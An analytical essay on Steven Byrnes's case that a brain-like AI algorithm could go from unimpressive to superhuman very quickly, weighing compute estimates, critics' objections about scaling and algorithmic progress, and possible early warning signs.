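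Whether a small group could do it depends heavily on which figure is right. The table assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that developers can divide the work perfectly.

| Operations needed | Time on 10 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 29 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 8 years | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 800 years | 290 days |

At the central estimate, finishing within a month would take about 1,000 chips, which is within reach of a start-up but not a hobbyist. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000, which implies about $670,000 for 10²⁴. The commenter expected the price to fall to less than a sixth of its 2025 level within five years. Thousands of organisations could therefore afford one such run, even if Byrnes is too optimistic about what a single graphics card can do.

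The comparison with a training run can mislead, partly because the count starts at birth and leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain's architecture and drives. Researchers who recovered only a learning rule might have to repeat part of that search, while those who also copied the architecture and drives would not.

Carlsmith's figure is also an estimate of how much computation would be enough with suitable software, and a first attempt could easily waste most of the computation it uses. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that the known ways to learn more from each example mostly use more computation. Its author thinks training an AGI probably requires at least 1,000 times the computation that today's best consumer graphics card can provide.

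Ordinary chips are also badly suited to some of the work. A comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* argues that the limit is how fast they can read memory. A model with 10¹⁴ synapses that uses each about once a second must read roughly 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090, a top gaming card, can read about 10¹², so one model would need about 100 cards. Byrnes thinks the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests. The commenter replies that circuits that run efficiently usually aren't compact and need the extra connections anyway.

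### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes expects that once a brain-like algorithm does anything impressive, making it superhuman in nearly every field will take only 0 to 30 person-years of further work. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models.

Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty comes before anyone notices the algorithm. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like learner would have to work up to language and reasoning, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games starting from random moves. Because language models set a high standard, the new system would attract little attention until it could do something they couldn't. By then, Byrnes argues, it would have almost everything it needed. He compares it to the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a sign language with its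 own grammar, although nobody had taught them one.

Engineers could then improve on the brain in ways that evolution couldn't. They could add neurons, run the program faster, make it more curious, copy it, and combine what the copies had learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could consult the existing papers on how the brain works, which Byrnes estimates number 100,000. He estimates that the whole transition would take two years or less, and doesn't rule out a single training run going from unimpressive to superhuman within a week.

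Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes the speed of such a transition with a simple ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skill and effort that people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Many forecasts of rapid progress rely on AI doing its own research, which increases optimisation power. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low, so the jump he describes doesn't require an AI that improves itself.

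The consequences would be severe if he is right. He expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train the new system. He also doubts that anyone would sell a weaker version first, because developers would have little need for early revenue and engineers could make the next version far better in the time it took to prepare a product. People would therefore get almost no practice with brain-like AI before it surpassed them, and its makers might still not know which drives to give it.

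All this depends on there being no slow step between a useful system and a superhuman one. Byrnes says he can't think of what such a step would be, but that is a weak reason for confidence about an algorithm nobody has seen.

### What could slow it down

Several researchers who replied to Byrnes suggested that progress would come in slow steps. One expects the first working version to be much less efficient than the brain. Companies would run it on large clusters, and improving its efficiency 1,000-fold would take time. On those clusters, it could be doing much of the work of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

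Language models give some idea of how long. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, collects estimates that their algorithmic efficiency improves about three- to fourfold a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold improvement would take five to six years. But it can be much quicker to match an ability that someone has already demonstrated. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by an AI safety institute, expects the computation needed to match an existing ability to fall about 20-fold in the next year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, the 1,000-fold improvement would take

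ln 1,000 / ln 20 ≈ 2.3 years

which is not far beyond Byrnes's upper limit. He doubts that either rate applies to brain-like AI, because he thinks the long series of improvements to language models reflects their dependence on huge amounts of data and computation.

Some evidence suggests that those improvements depend on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations from small models, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated that other innovations added less than another 10-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that many past improvements help more when developers use more computation. If the brain's algorithm is similar, a small laboratory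 might see little benefit from it and abandon it, while a company with a large cluster would discover what it could do.

Another reply to Byrnes is that natural selection improves a brain one small change at a time, so the algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. Researchers might find 5 of 20 such parts, build something moderately capable, and then struggle for years with the other 15. A different commenter answers that inventors developed the steam engine through simpler engines that worked, but engineers who copied the finished engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until they added the last piece. Both outcomes are possible, but the engine comparison assumes that nobody can substitute an existing method for a missing part, and AI engineers would probably try to do that.

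AlphaZero is also a less convincing precedent than Byrnes suggests. The critic who expects large clusters to come first notes that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computation to become far better than any human as it needs to become skilled. If ten chips were enough to train the skilled version, training the superhuman version in the same time would take 300 to 3,000.

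He also thinks developers would combine the new algorithm with language models, which would make its abilities arrive more gradually. Byrnes doubts that combining them would work, because a person who automatically repeated what others said would learn less. But developers could use a language model to explain things to the new algorithm or check its work without making the algorithm imitate anyone, and it would be surprising if none of these combinations helped.

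Learning also takes time. A program that learned at human speed would need 20 years to reach adult ability, so it would have to learn about 520 times as fast to get there in the two weeks that Byrnes expects. Faster chips, practice in simulations and many copies learning at once could supply much of that speedup. They would help less when the program has to wait for real-world results, since a customer may take days to answer and a cell culture may take weeks to grow.

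The more capable the AI already in use, the fewer easy opportunities it leaves for a new system. It might already have fixed the software flaws that the new system would exploit and made the most profitable trades. Byrnes attributes this argument to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and replies that a large enough jump in capability would create opportunities that no existing system could have used. That seems right for a jump as large as the one Byrnes imagines, but existing AI would offer more protection against a smaller one.

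Competitors might also catch up quickly if they could train on the system's answers. Patel cites an Epoch finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, and he thinks this is because their makers can train on the closed models' answers. A company that kept a brain-like system private would prevent this, and its lead would then last until someone leaked the algorithm or found it independently.

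Lower electricity use wouldn't necessarily make AI more capable. If Flourish met its 50-watt target with a machine that did the same work as one 600-watt chip, a company could run 12 of these machines on the electricity one chip uses. Efficiency usually triples each year, so this gain would equal a little over two years of progress, provided the machines could both train and run models. That would be a large commercial advantage, but it wouldn't by itself let a model learn anything new.

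### No gain, a useful component or a replacement

The extracted algorithm might be no better than what developers already have. Several newer network designs, including Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as transformers but not much better, and one of Byrnes's commenters takes this as a sign that they all face the same limit. Biologically realistic alternatives to backpropagation have so far failed to match it on the largest models. An early sign that the extracted algorithm was no better would be that its advantage over a well-tuned transformer shrank as researchers gave both systems more data and computation. A company could still sell the algorithm for its low power use.

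A useful component would improve existing AI without replacing it. One recent method trains a language model on simple computer-generated patterns before text, which makes its later training about 1.5 times as fast. Ordinary progress is three- to fourfold a year, so this speedup equals about four months of it. A better rule for continual learning could add much more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

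The early sign of a useful component would be a controlled test in which adding the new rule to a standard model greatly reduced the data it needed, and the benefit lasted as the model grew. The largest AI companies would then adopt it within months and gain more from it than a small laboratory could, because they already have the models, chips and customers. Adoption could still be dangerous if it sped up systems that people already struggle to control, but other developers and governments would probably see it happening.

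A replacement would learn most things better than today's methods and make language models unnecessary. It should pass a test like Byrnes's driving test, learning several unrelated skills from roughly as much experience as a person would need, without a language model's help. Researchers could look for an earlier sign in small systems by checking whether the experience needed to learn a new task falls much faster with size than it does in existing networks. It would be even stronger evidence if a group of these learners invented a language with its own grammar without ever having encountered a language.

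Byrnes expects any warning of a replacement to be short. In his view, the algorithm could remain an obscure research topic until shortly before it became superhuman, and the laboratory that saw the first sign might not publish it. If the critics are right that the algorithm would need large clusters and improve slowly, weaker versions would be in use for a year or more before it became superhuman. Tests on small systems would be most valuable if Byrnes is right, but they are also the tests most likely to miss an algorithm that works well only at large scale.
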